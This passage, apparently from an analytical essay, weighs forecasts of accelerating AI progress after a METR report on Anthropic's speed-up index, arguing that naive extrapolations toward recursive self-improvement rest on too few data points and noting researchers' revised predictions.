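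The same limitation applies to forecasts that extend the trend upwards. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Only the first step has happened. Two slopes show only that the pace changed once, which is consistent with many later paths, including the one in the table above. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter probably covered the easier tasks first, so the last quarter may take much longer than the first.

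Rodriguez also notes that METR's doubling comes a few months earlier than the equivalent speed-up in *AI 2027*. The measures differ slightly because the scenario's multiplier counts only progress in algorithms, while Anthropic's index also rises with computing power. If algorithms and computing each contributed half of the old growth, and computing's contribution has not sped up, the contribution from algorithms would have to triple for the total to double. Anthropic would then be further ahead of the scenario than the headline figure suggests.

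Several people who follow the subject closely changed their minds after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. thezvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. These reactions show that most of them had predicted less acceleration than METR found. They are not further evidence that the acceleration will continue, because they rest on the same report.

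The next year may be harder to interpret than the last, whatever the value of r. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If companies do slow down, the index will flatten for a reason unrelated to ideas getting harder to find.
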